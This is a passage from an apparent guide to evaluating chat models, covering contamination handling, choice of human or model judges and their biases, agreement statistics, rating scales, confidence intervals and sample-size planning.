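If the model is still in development, the developer can remove the overlapping training examples and keep the test prompts. The *Tulu 3* team treated a training dataset as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the examples in any of the team's tests. If the overlap was with a held-out test, the team dropped the whole dataset. If it was with a test used during development, the team removed only the matching examples when dropping the whole dataset would have hurt the model significantly. Rounds of this cleaning caused small drops in performance.

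Once training is over, the evaluator has to change the test or how they report it. The best option is to replace a flagged prompt with a reserve prompt from the same stratum, such as one difficult coding prompt with another. Every model has to answer the replacement, including those that never trained on the original. The evaluator should choose replacements before seeing the votes, or they may be tempted to look harder for problems with prompts their preferred model lost.

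Removing flagged prompts without replacing them takes less work, but it can change the mix of categories. If most of the flagged prompts are writing requests, a model that is better at writing than at other tasks will get a lower overall score even if contamination had no effect. The evaluator can avoid this by keeping each category's original weight.

If the votes have already been collected, the evaluator can report the result with and without the flagged prompts. *SRPO* reports both, even though its three matches were harmless, and the score was 81.2 with them and 81.0 without. The comparison is useful only if enough clean prompts remain. In one of GPT-3's reading tests, only 38 of 7,353 examples were clean, and the model scored about 10 points higher on those than on the whole test, which is the opposite of what contamination would cause.

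The report should also describe what kind of check was possible. For example, an evaluator might write: "The developer searched model A's fine-tuning data, but not its pretraining data, for eight-word sequences covering more than half of a prompt. It found nine possible matches among 300 prompts, and two readers confirmed four of them, all writing prompts. Nobody could search model B's data. Model A's net win margin is +6.0 points with all the prompts and +4.7 without the four confirmed matches." If the evaluator tested the model's behaviour instead, the report should give the smallest share of contaminated prompts that the test could reliably have detected. Readers need to know when nobody checked, because they could otherwise assume that the prompts were clean.

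## Who should judge, and on what scale

Secret, well-balanced prompts can still give a misleading result if the wrong people judge the answers. Judges can be crowd workers, trained staff, subject experts, the study's own authors or a model, and they differ in what they notice and what they cost.

Crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online, are plentiful and resemble a product's ordinary users more than specialists do. For the HUMAINE study, reported in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people at £9 an hour through Prolific, the recruitment company where the three researchers work.

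Trained staff take longer and check more. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used 15 raters, who had to complete five practice examples before starting. They checked facts when necessary and wrote a reason for every verdict. Each pair of answers took 12 minutes and cost about $5 at $25 an hour.

Experts can find mistakes that other raters would miss, but GDPval's professionals cost $86 per judgement. Researchers can judge their own study at no extra cost, and they know what each prompt is meant to test. But they know which result they want, and they may recognise their own model's style without seeing its name. They are most useful for trying out the prompts and instructions before the real test.

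A model judge is by far the cheapest option. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested nine ways of reducing bias in five model judges, and the setup that agreed best with the reference verdicts cost about a tenth of a cent per judgement.

| Judge | Cost of a judgement | Best use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | About £2.25 for a conversation and five verdicts (HUMAINE) | Everyday requests | Missing factual errors |
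| Trained staff | About $5 (PRIMEAPE) | Requests with a clear written standard | Learning the same habits from one employer |
| Experts | $86 (GDPval) | Professional and technical work | Too few judgements |
| Authors | No separate fee | Pilots | Wanting a particular result |
| Model judge | $0.001 to $0.015 (Soumik) | Frequent tests of new versions | The same bias in every judgement |

### The case for model judges

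At the pace and pay of the raters in *HREF*, 2,000 human judgements cost $1,600. Soumik's best setup could make the same number for about $2, so a developer could test every new version of a model on the day it was ready. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers on five qualities, and estimated that human scoring would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

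A model judge also doesn't get tired, and it can apply the same instructions next year, when a new group of raters might have different standards. People are an imperfect standard because they often disagree with each other. If a model agrees with people as often as they agree among themselves, replacing it with another person would not make the verdicts much more reliable. Supporters of model judges would rather use people's time to check a sample of the model's judgements.

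LIMA included an early test of GPT-4 as a judge. It gave GPT-4 the same instructions as the human raters and compared all their verdicts on 50 pairs of answers. It measured agreement with tie-discounted accuracy, which gives two judges one point for the same verdict, half a point if only one of them called a tie, and nothing if they chose opposite winners. If two raters agree on 34 pairs, differ by a tie on 12 and choose opposite winners on 4, their score is (34 + 6)/50 = 80%.

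| Judges compared | Tie-discounted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two crowd workers | 82% |
| Crowd worker and author | 81% |
| Two authors | 78% |
| Crowd worker and GPT-4 | 78% |
| Author and GPT-4 | 79% |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as the authors agreed with each other. With only 50 pairs, each score has a standard error of 4 or 5 points, so the order of the five scores means little. The measure is also lenient, since two raters who chose A, B or a tie at random would score 56%. They would give the same verdict a third of the time, and exactly one of them would choose a tie four-ninths of the time, which earns half credit (1/3 + 1/2 × 4/9).

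### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa corrects for lucky agreement between two raters. Suppose they each decide whether 100 answers are acceptable.

| | Rater 2: yes | Rater 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: yes | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Rater 1: no | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 30 = 75 answers. If each had said yes just as often but at random, they would have agreed on 0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 51% of the answers. Kappa is the agreement above that level, divided by the most that was possible:

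kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.49

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. When nearly all the answers are good, kappa can be low even though the raters rarely differ. Suppose both raters accept 85 of 100 answers, both reject 5, and each rejects 5 that the other accepts. They agree 90% of the time, but they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so kappa is only 0.44. A report should therefore give the percentage agreement and the table of counts along with kappa.

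Neither measure shows whether the raters are right. Two people who both overlook a wrong date agree perfectly.

### Testing the model judges

LIMA's comparison was small and is now old. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), who work for the freelance marketplace Upwork, describe a much larger one in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*. They hired professional writers to write conversations and had models supply an alternative reply at each turn. Their dataset, UPHELD, has 30,715 sets of labels, each from five raters. The raters judged how closely a reply matched the writer's own in content and style, and whether it was a reasonable way to continue, rather than choosing between two models.

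The average kappa between raters was 0.33, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. The table shows how often a model judge gave the most common human verdict.

| Agreement among the five raters | Judge using a five-point scale | Judge answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Two agreed | 34% | 76% |
| Three or four agreed | 38% | 80% |
| All five agreed | 63% | 93% |

The yes-or-no judge has an easier task, since a guess is right half the time. Both versions matched people best where people agreed with each other, which suggests that an evaluator could leave the clear cases to a model. But the evaluator needs several human verdicts on an item to know that it is clear, and on the five-point scale the judge missed more than a third of even the unanimous verdicts.

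In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied requests with no single right answer, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They collected 25 human judgements on each item, 31,250 in total. Model judges agreed less with the average human rating when raters disagreed with each other and when the answers were of similar quality. Any judge would do somewhat worse on answers of similar quality, because there is less difference to detect, but a comparison between two leading models consists largely of such cases.

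How well a model judges also varies with the task. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues tested 11 models on 20 datasets. On categorical judgements, GPT-4o's agreement with people averaged a kappa of 0.28. It reached 0.84 on one instruction-following test and fell to −0.24 on a set of safety judgements, where people didn't agree much with each other either. On graded scales, the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. The researchers suggest that models and non-experts may both rely on surface features. If so, a model's agreement with crowd workers is weak evidence that it can find errors.

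Results from later models are inconclusive. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 12 judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested, matched the human verdict 68.8% of the time. Always giving the most common verdict would have matched it 66.0% of the time, mainly because raters called so many ties on safety and truthfulness. Gemini did much better than that rule on a measure that gives rare and common verdicts equal weight. Each question had only one human verdict, so some mismatches may reflect one rater's taste.

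### Favouring its own answers

Llama 2 had a bigger lead when Meta's own judge was used than when GPT-4 was the judge, and newer judges can be biased in a similar way. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being shown which model wrote which.

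A model might rank its own answer first because that answer is the best, so the researchers compared each model's ranking of its own answer with the average ranking from the other seven. If the others rank an answer fourth on average and its own model ranks it third, the bias is +1. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. They did so even when the names were hidden, and revealing the names slightly reduced the bias. Because this comparison is only between models, it can't show whether doctors would have agreed with a model's ranking of its own answer or with the other seven.

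PRIMEAPE compares model judges with people and found self-preference in nine of the 12 cases where a judge assessed answers from its own model family. Yang, Hu and colleagues tested 20 models on pairs of answers of nearly equal quality and found that stronger models were no fairer than weaker ones. Having the judge assess each quality separately reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

Not every judge has this bias. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found no overall self-preference in GPT-5.4 on tasks where models use software tools. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found none in GPT-OSS-120b, the only model it tested on its own summaries. The safest choice is still a judge from a company with no model in the comparison. A panel of judges could reduce the effect of one model's preference, but it may not be more accurate. In PRIMEAPE, a majority vote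 of the five best judges matched people 68.2% of the time, slightly less often than the best judge alone.

### Length, formatting and order

Ten of PRIMEAPE's 12 judges chose the longer answer more often than people did. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which long medical answers still scored well when paired with unrelated questions. Formatting can matter even more. Soumik measured a style bias of 0.10 to 0.76 in the five judges, mostly in favour of headings, bullets and bold type over plain prose. The bias from answer order was at most 0.04. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 kinds of bias and found that even strong judges were highly susceptible to several.

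Human raters have biases too, so they aren't always right when they disagree with a model judge. Raters tend to reward assertive wording and under-report factual errors, according to Petrova and colleagues' summary of *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They also cite Li and colleagues (2024), who found that people gave more weight than advanced models did to whether an answer took their side, and less to its errors. Tidy formatting may explain why people rated WizardLM's answers to hard prompts more favorably than GPT-4 did.

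Human raters don't always prefer longer answers. UPHELD's raters scored GPT-3.5 higher than the newer GPT-4o, and when the researchers examined 60 of the replies, GPT-4o's seemed wordier and less engaging. But the instructions had told raters to mark down replies that were wordier than the writer's own, so different instructions might have reversed the result.

NVIDIA's raters for Nemotron-4 scored each answer's quality and separately said whether it was too short, just right or too long.

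| Length | Nemotron-4 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | 0.49% | 0.25% |
| Just right | 79.41% | 74.02% |
| Too long | 20.10% | 25.74% |

NVIDIA found that the extra question about length improved the results by helping to separate raters' preferences about length from their judgments of helpfulness. The question also helps readers interpret a narrow win. Nemotron-4 beat GPT-4 by about 3 points overall, but raters were also less likely to find its answers too long than GPT-4's, so length may have contributed to the win.

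Another check is to recalculate the win rate using only pairs of answers that are similar in length. If model A wins 60% of all comparisons but only 51% of these, most of its lead is associated with differences in length. The raters may still have been right to prefer the longer answers if those contained more useful advice.

An evaluator can control for order in a model judge by running every pair twice. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) swaps the answers and counts a win only if the judge picks the same one both times, and a tie otherwise. With people this would double the cost, and they might remember the pair, so shuffling the order is more practical. Checking the totals for each position is still worthwhile. Excluding ties, PRIMEAPE's raters preferred answer A in roughly 60% of judgements on every quality except safety. As with *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the cause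 could be the position or the models that appeared there more often.

### How much human checking is enough

Collecting more judgements from a biased judge doesn't remove the bias. If a preference for long answers adds 6 points to model A's win rate, it will still add 6 points after a million judgements. But people can measure the bias on a random sample and subtract it.

Suppose a model judge compares A and B on 2,000 prompts, with no ties, and A wins 58%. People then judge a random 200 of the same pairs. In this sample, A wins 58% according to the model judge and 52% according to people. Subtracting the 6-point difference from the model judge's result on all 2,000 prompts gives a corrected win rate of 52%.

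The value of the 2,000 model judgements depends on how often the model agrees with people. If it agrees with them on 70% of pairs, close to the 71.0% that Soumik's best setup achieved, the corrected figure has a standard error of about 4 points. The 200 human judgements alone give a standard error of about 3.5 points, so adding the model's judgements doesn't help. At 90% agreement, the standard error falls to about 2.5 points, and the model judge is well worth using.

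Model judges are a good choice where they usually agree with human judges, as they may on simple instructions, and a poor choice for close contests on open-ended requests. The evaluator should measure agreement separately in each category by having people check a random sample of the model's verdicts. If people check only the verdicts that look odd, they will miss those that are plausible but wrong.

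### Mistakes and differences of taste

Raters may disagree because some of them have made a mistake or because they like different things. Suppose seven out of ten raters prefer an email that asks for the wrong deposit amount, because they didn't check the figure. The majority is wrong, and adding more raters who don't check would not help. If seven out of ten prefer a formal email to a friendly one, nobody has made a mistake, and the other three would still be happier with the friendly one.

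To tell mistakes from differences in preference, an evaluator can show raters the evidence on a disputed fact. Raters who had overlooked the fact will usually change their verdict, while those who prefer a formal tone will keep theirs. The evaluator can also repeat some pairs a week later, since a rater who reverses many verdicts probably had no firm preference. Including obviously bad answers helps to catch careless raters. UPHELD included random replies, and raters correctly gave them the lowest scores.

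HUMAINE looked for differences between groups of raters. Participants in the US and UK chose their own topics and sent each message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, they picked a winner or a tie for each of five questions. The researchers recruited from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics, then weighted the results to match the census.

Age made the biggest difference. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

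Some differences in rank between groups would be expected by chance, since many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But the groups were of similar size, so chance doesn't easily explain why age mattered about twice as much as ethnicity. A more serious problem is that participants chose their own topics, so older and younger people may have asked for different things. The models' ranks could then differ even if everyone had the same taste. Giving all the age groups the same prompts would settle this. Prolific also sells access to participants from chosen groups, so it has an interest in showing that the choice of group matters.

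Other preferences seem to vary less. *HumT DumT* (2025) found that people generally preferred answers that sounded less human, and that race, gender, age and familiarity with language models made no significant difference.

When groups of raters differ in their preferences, the mix of raters can decide the result, just as the mix of prompts can. Suppose model A wins 60% of comparisons with younger raters and 40% with older ones. If 80% of raters are young, A wins 56% overall. But if half the product's users are young and half are old, the correct figure is 50%.

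### Choosing a scale

On the simplest scale, raters choose the better answer and can't declare a tie. When the answers seem equal they have to guess, which adds noise but doesn't favour either model if the order is random. Ranking several answers at once gives more information per reading, since a ranking of four answers contains six comparisons, but the rater has to keep all four in mind. Absolute levels, such as LIMA's "fail", "pass" and "excellent", tend to produce more ties. NVIDIA used five levels plus one for complete failure, then converted the scores into wins and losses, which helps explain why nearly half of its comparisons were ties.

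The wording of the question matters as much as the number of options. In UPHELD's pilot, people struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable, so the researchers switched to a yes-or-no question about one reply. HUMAINE's participants called a tie in only 10% of comparisons when choosing an overall winner, but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. An ordinary chat about cooking gives people little basis for comparing two models' ethics, so an evaluation meant to cover safety has to include prompts that test it.

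An overall verdict can also hide a trade-off. In 10.2% of PRIMEAPE's pairs, the rater preferred one answer on one quality but the other answer on a different quality. For most evaluations, it is probably enough to ask one overall question and one or two about specific qualities, such as accuracy.

Meta's raters for Llama 3 used a seven-point scale, but slight preferences did not count as wins. Suppose ten raters give these verdicts on that scale:

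| Verdict | Raters | Points for A |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | 0 | +3 |
| A better | 1 | +2 |
| A slightly better | 5 | +1 |
| About the same | 1 | 0 |
| B slightly better | 0 | −1 |
| B better | 2 | −2 |
| B much better | 1 | −3 |

The result depends on the rule for counting them.

| Rule | A wins | Ties | B wins | A's net win margin | A's win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every preference counts | 6 | 1 | 3 | +30 points | 67% |
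| Only "better" or "much better" counts | 1 | 6 | 3 | −20 points | 25% |

Model A wins under one rule and loses under the other. The points average (5 + 2 − 4 − 3)/10 = 0, which is a draw.

Meta's rule keeps slight preferences, which may be little more than guesses, from deciding the outcome. But if users slightly prefer A every day, the rule discards a real preference. Averaging uses all the verdicts, but it assumes that one "much better" is worth three "slightly betters", and nobody has shown that raters use the words that way. The evaluator should choose a rule before seeing the verdicts and publish the count at each of the seven points, so that readers can apply a different rule.

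### Can raters judge hard prompts?

Much of the evidence about raters comes from fairly easy requests. Mikhailov and colleagues chose most of their English prompts so that raters wouldn't need specialist knowledge. In HUMAINE, a model judged that 92.6% of the conversations had achieved what the user wanted. Neither study shows whether people can tell a correct proof from a convincing wrong one.

An evaluator can plant errors in answers to test whether raters can judge a given kind of prompt. Suppose an expert inserts one serious mistake into each of 20 good answers, and the raters compare each flawed answer with the original. If they prefer the original 18 times, they can probably judge prompts of that kind. If they prefer it 11 times, they are close to guessing, and their preferences on similar prompts will mostly reflect style.

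Raters who do badly may only need more time or better tools. Raters who can run a program don't have to guess whether it works, and those with a search engine can check a quotation. A reference answer helps when there is one right result. Raters should also have a "cannot judge" option. Without it, they are likely to call a tie when they are unsure, and the evaluator will mistake their uncertainty for a sign that the models are equally good. Prompts they still can't judge need experts, even if that means judging 50 prompts instead of 500.

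A model can help by listing possible errors for a person to check. But in PRIMEAPE, model judges often gave reasons that supported their own verdicts even when people disagreed with those verdicts. The rater should therefore check each error against the answer and an outside source, rather than accept it because the explanation sounds convincing. It is also better for the rater to record a verdict before seeing the list, so that the evaluator can see how often the model changed the rater's mind and whether the change was right.

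## How much a small evaluation can show

Two equally good models will rarely win the same number of comparisons, so an evaluator has to work out whether a gap is bigger than chance would produce. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, published in June 2026, Mei and colleagues found that only 9% of the 284 papers they read in full reported any statistical measures for their human evaluation. None had calculated beforehand how many judgements it needed. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 23,040, with a median of 170, and the median number of raters was three. Those medians exclude the 15% of papers that gave no sample size and the 23% that gave no number of raters.

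Automatically scored benchmarks are not much better than human evaluations when it comes to statistical testing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that only 16.0% of them had done any.

### The margin of error of a win margin

To find how far chance could move a net win margin, score each judgement +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The average score is the margin, w − l, where w is the share of wins and l the share of losses. Wins and losses both have a square of 1, so the average squared score is w + l. Subtracting the square of the average gives the variance of a single judgement, and dividing by the number of judgements, n, gives the variance of the margin. The standard error is the square root of that:

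standard error = √((w + l − (w − l)²) / n)

About 95% of the time, the measured margin will be within 1.96 standard errors of the true margin. The range from 1.96 standard errors below the measured margin to 1.96 standard errors above it is called a 95% confidence interval.

Nemotron-4 won 28.19% of its comparisons with GPT-4, tied 46.57% and lost 25.24%. These percentages fit 115 wins, 190 ties and 103 losses, a total of 408 judgements, which would be three for each of the 136 prompts. The total is an inference, but NVIDIA's figures on answer length support it, since the smallest, 0.25%, is one in 408.

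With 408 independent judgements, the standard error is √((0.5343 − 0.0009)/408) = 3.6 points. The margin is 2.9 points, give or take 7, so the true margin could plausibly be anywhere from −4 to +10. NVIDIA's result is good evidence that the two models were close, but very weak evidence that Nemotron-4 was better.

Results for single categories are much less certain. An average category has about 14 prompts, or 42 judgements, which gives a margin of error of about ±22 points if ties are as common there as overall. For extraction, which has eight prompts, the margin is ±29 points.

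### Judgements of the same prompt

These figures assume that each judgement is independent, but three raters reading the same two emails will often agree. If they always agree, the second and third raters add no information, and NVIDIA in effect had 136 judgements instead of 408. The margin of error is then ±12 points overall, ±38 for a category of 14 prompts and ±51 for extraction.

Statisticians call such groups of related judgements clusters. They measure the loss of information with the design effect:

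design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of judgements per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between two judgements of the same prompt. Dividing the total number of judgements by the design effect gives the number of independent judgements that would be equally informative.

| ρ | Design effect with three raters | Equivalent independent judgements | Margin of error for Nemotron-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
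| 0 | 1.0 | 408 | ±7 points |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 255 | ±9 points |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 204 | ±10 points |
| 1 | 3.0 | 136 | ±12 points |

Kappa is a rough guide to ρ. The average kappa in UPHELD was 0.33, so a reasonable guess for Nemotron-4's margin of error is about ±9 points.

Prompts can form clusters too. MGSM has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and a model that can't solve a problem in French will probably fail it in German as well. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that allowing for this made the standard error 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. For DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled. An evaluator who translates 100 chat prompts into five languages therefore has far fewer than 500 independent prompts.

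Ratings by the same person are also clustered, because that person's habits affect all of them. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used social media comments that people had labelled in batches of 20. They simulated two models, one with some random errors added, and counted how many labels it took to tell them apart on eight measures. When they ignored that the same people had labelled a whole batch, 500 labels seemed to be enough for seven of the measures. Once they accounted for this, five measures needed 2,500 labels and the other three needed 1,000.

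Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing (2026), who found that standard errors in typical evaluations were 40% to 60% too small. When a published margin of error is ±5 points, the true margin may be closer to ±10.

The usual remedy is to treat all the judgements of a prompt as one unit. The evaluator averages the scores for each prompt and calculates the standard error from those averages. Prompts that are variations on one idea should also be grouped as one unit. *evalci* (2026) describes free software for calculations like these.

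### Intervals for small counts

LIMA's test set included 30 sensitive prompts, and Zhou and colleagues judged that the model responded safely to 24 of them, or 80%. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 7.3 percentage points here, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 66% to 94%.

This normal interval has two faults when the sample is small. It assumes that chance errors are symmetrical, although the true rate can be far below an observed rate near 100% but only slightly above it. If LIMA had responded safely to 28 of the 30 prompts, for example, the interval would reach 102%. The formula also estimates the size of the error from the observed rate, which may be far off. If all 30 responses had been safe, p(1 − p) would be zero, and the formula would imply certainty that the model is always safe.

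Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested several methods of calculating intervals for a score, using 80,000 simulated evaluations with known true scores. Even with 100 questions, intervals from one method contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Bootstrap intervals, made by resampling the data thousands of times, were also too narrow.

The Wilson interval did well. Rather than relying on the observed rate to estimate the error, it tests every possible true rate and keeps those that could plausibly have produced the observed result. With z = 1.96, its ends are

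(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts. The 95% Wilson interval for that result is 62.7% to 90.5%, so its true rate of unsafe responses to such prompts could plausibly be anywhere from about one in ten to more than one in three.

| Method | 24 safe out of 30 | 30 safe out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 65.7% to 94.3% | 100% to 100% |
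| Wilson | 62.7% to 90.5% | 88.6% to 100% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 61.4% to 92.3% | 88.4% to 100% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 62.5% to 90.4% | 88.8% to 99.9% |

The exact method guarantees at least 95% coverage, so its intervals are usually wider than necessary. The Bayesian method starts from an assumption about which rates are likely and updates it with the data. If the starting assumption is right, there is a 95% chance that the true rate is inside the Bayesian interval, which is what most people wrongly take the other kinds of interval to mean.

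A Bayesian calculation can also give the probability that one model is better. Assuming every mix of wins, ties and losses was equally likely beforehand, the probability that Nemotron-4 was better than GPT-4 is about 79% if the 408 judgements were independent, and about 68% if the three raters always agreed.

LIMA responded safely to six of the ten malicious prompts among these 30, which gives a Wilson interval of 31% to 83%. It must have responded safely to 18 of the other 20, a rate 30 points higher. But if it were equally safe on both kinds of prompt, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about one time in seven. LIMA gave excellent answers to 50% of the 50 original prompts (interval 37% to 63%) and 45% of the 20 unfamiliar ones (26% to 66%). These results are consistent with Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that LIMA generalises well, but also with a large drop in quality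 on unfamiliar prompts.

Miller recommends standard errors based on the normal approximation, adjusted for clusters where necessary. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the adjusted errors are unreliable when a test has few questions, and they recommend a Bayesian model of the clusters instead. This doesn't contradict Miller, whose formulas are meant for tests with many questions. The choice of method will seldom change the conclusion for the overall result on several hundred prompts, but it can for a category with 14 prompts, so the ±22 and ±38 above are only rough guides.

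### How many comparisons to collect

Before collecting judgements, an evaluator should decide how small a difference matters and work out how many judgements are needed to detect it. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if two equally good models would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed less than 5% of the time. The power of a test is its chance of getting a significant result when a difference of a given size exists, and 80% is a common target.

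Suppose that model A's true win rate without ties is p. The number of decisive comparisons (those that aren't ties) needed for 80% power is

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from the 80% target. The last column of the table adds the ties an evaluator would also collect if ties were as common as in NVIDIA's evaluation.

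| True split without ties | Decisive comparisons needed | Total with 47% ties |
|---|---|---|
| 52:48 | About 4,900 | About 9,200 |
| 55:45 | About 780 | About 1,460 |
| 60:40 | 194 | About 360 |
| 70:30 | 47 | 88 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many comparisons. Excluding ties, Nemotron-4's split with GPT-4 was about 53:47. NVIDIA would have needed around 4,800 independent judgements to reliably detect a true difference of that size, about 12 times as many as it seems to have had. An evaluation with 170 decisive comparisons, the median sample size in Mei's review, can reliably detect only splits of about 61:39 or wider.

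Some researchers report the statistical power of their comparisons. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), which introduces an automatic measure of whether a simplified legal sentence keeps its meaning, reports a power of 0.33 for comparing its two best measures, which means the test would fail to detect a real difference about two times out of three.

Low power also makes significant results misleading. With 100 decisive comparisons, model A needs about 60 wins for significance. If its true win rate is 55%, every significant result in its favor will overstate that rate by at least 5 points. Readers who see only significant results will overestimate the difference between the models.

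A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the models are equally good. To show that they are, the evaluator should decide in advance how small a difference is negligible, say 3 points, and collect enough data for the whole confidence interval to fit between −3 and +3. With NVIDIA's share of ties, this would take about 2,300 independent judgements even if the measured margin were exactly zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets such limits beforehand. It also compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is known to be zero. Raters in a human evaluation could likewise compare pairs of answers from one model, and a clear preference for one sample would point to a fault in the procedure.

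When the goal is to rank several models, it is easier to choose a sample size by simulation than by formula. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) simulated its evaluation 300 times at each sample size and counted how often the systems came out in the right order. They did so 87% of the time with a sample size of 60 and 92% with 80. Its target was 90%, so it treated 80 as the minimum for human raters and aimed for about 100. The result of such a simulation depends on guesses about how far apart the systems are.

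### More prompts or more raters

An evaluator who can pay for 600 judgements could collect one for each of 600 prompts or ten for each of 60. With ρ at 0.3 and NVIDIA's share of ties, the margins of error are:

| Design | Design effect | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 600 prompts, one judgement each | 1.0 | ±5.8 points |
| 200 prompts, three judgements each | 1.6 | ±7.4 points |
| 60 prompts, ten judgements each | 3.7 | ±11.2 points |

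If prompts cost nothing, one judgement per prompt is always the most precise design for estimating the average preference. But someone has to write and check each prompt, and when that is expensive, it makes sense to use each one more than once. The best number of judgements per prompt is roughly

m = √((cost of a prompt / cost of a judgement) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

If a prompt costs $20, a judgement costs $5 and the correlation between judgements of the same prompt (ρ) is 0.3, the most efficient number of judgements per prompt (m) is about 3. GDPval's tasks came from experienced professionals and went through several reviews, which made them expensive to produce, so collecting several judgements of each task was probably good value even at $86 per judgement.

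Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion from real data in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They took nearly 140,000 ratings, made by professional translators marking errors in machine translations, and repeatedly drew smaller studies from them to see which designs gave the same ranking each time. For a fixed budget, they recommend one rating per item. They also recommend that all raters do an equal share of the work and that one rater judge every system's version of a text, so that no system benefits from a lenient rater.

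Their data also show why varied items help so much. Raters who disagree about single documents can still agree about which system is better overall. When two raters ranked the English–Chinese systems on a single document, the average correlation between their rankings was only 0.29, but over all the documents they had both rated, it was 0.85.

Other studies support the opposite approach, collecting more ratings per item. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) found that, with a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer, collecting more than ten per item often made results more reproducible than adding items would. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could be worthwhile.

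Much of the conflict arises because the studies measure different things. Riley and colleagues wanted to know which system is best on average. The others test how closely a model's judgements match those of a group of people, often including how divided the group is. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, describe the goal as capturing "the nuance of human disagreement", and one rating per item can't measure disagreement. In the 2026 study of social media comments, one label per comment was enough to compare how well models matched the majority label, but comparing how well they matched the full spread of labels took ten or more. On conversations that people had labelled for safety, 40 or more labels per item did best even for the majority label, perhaps because a majority among three labels is unreliable when people are deeply divided.

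Researchers usually compare two chat models to find out which one people prefer on average, so most of the budget should go to new prompts. Having a second rater judge the responses to a random 100 of these prompts is enough to estimate ρ and report agreement.

The judgements should also come from many people. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) compared systems that read text aloud in Indian languages, and its ranking settled after about 200 raters with five systems and about 100 with seven. Those numbers may not apply to chat, but three raters can't represent the tastes of a product's users, however many prompts they judge.

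A confidence interval doesn't account for error from a poorly chosen judge. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Demo*, had small language models judge the same medical answers. One judge's ratings showed that patients who gave few details were more often advised to see a doctor than those who gave plenty. Another's showed the opposite, and both results were statistically significant. For human raters, *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) warns that a large group of raters and a large test set don't help if the raters are unlike the people the study is about.

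### Several answers to the same prompt

A chat model usually gives a different answer each time it receives a prompt, so part of any result depends on which answer the raters happened to see. Collecting more answers per prompt reduces this part of the error. Miller works through an example in which answers are either right or wrong and the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Two answers per question reduce the variance by a third, and four reduce it by half. Further answers help less and less, and the reduction cannot exceed two-thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions.

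When a program scores the test, collecting extra answers takes little extra work. In another of Miller's examples, two models answer 198 questions, and going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. In a human evaluation, every extra answer needs another judgement, which would usually be more useful on a new prompt.

If three people are going to judge each prompt anyway, the evaluator can generate three pairs of answers and give each person a different pair. The average then depends less on one lucky answer, and the evaluator doesn't have to pay for more judgements. But raters may disagree just because they saw different answers, so the evaluator needs some shared pairs to measure agreement.

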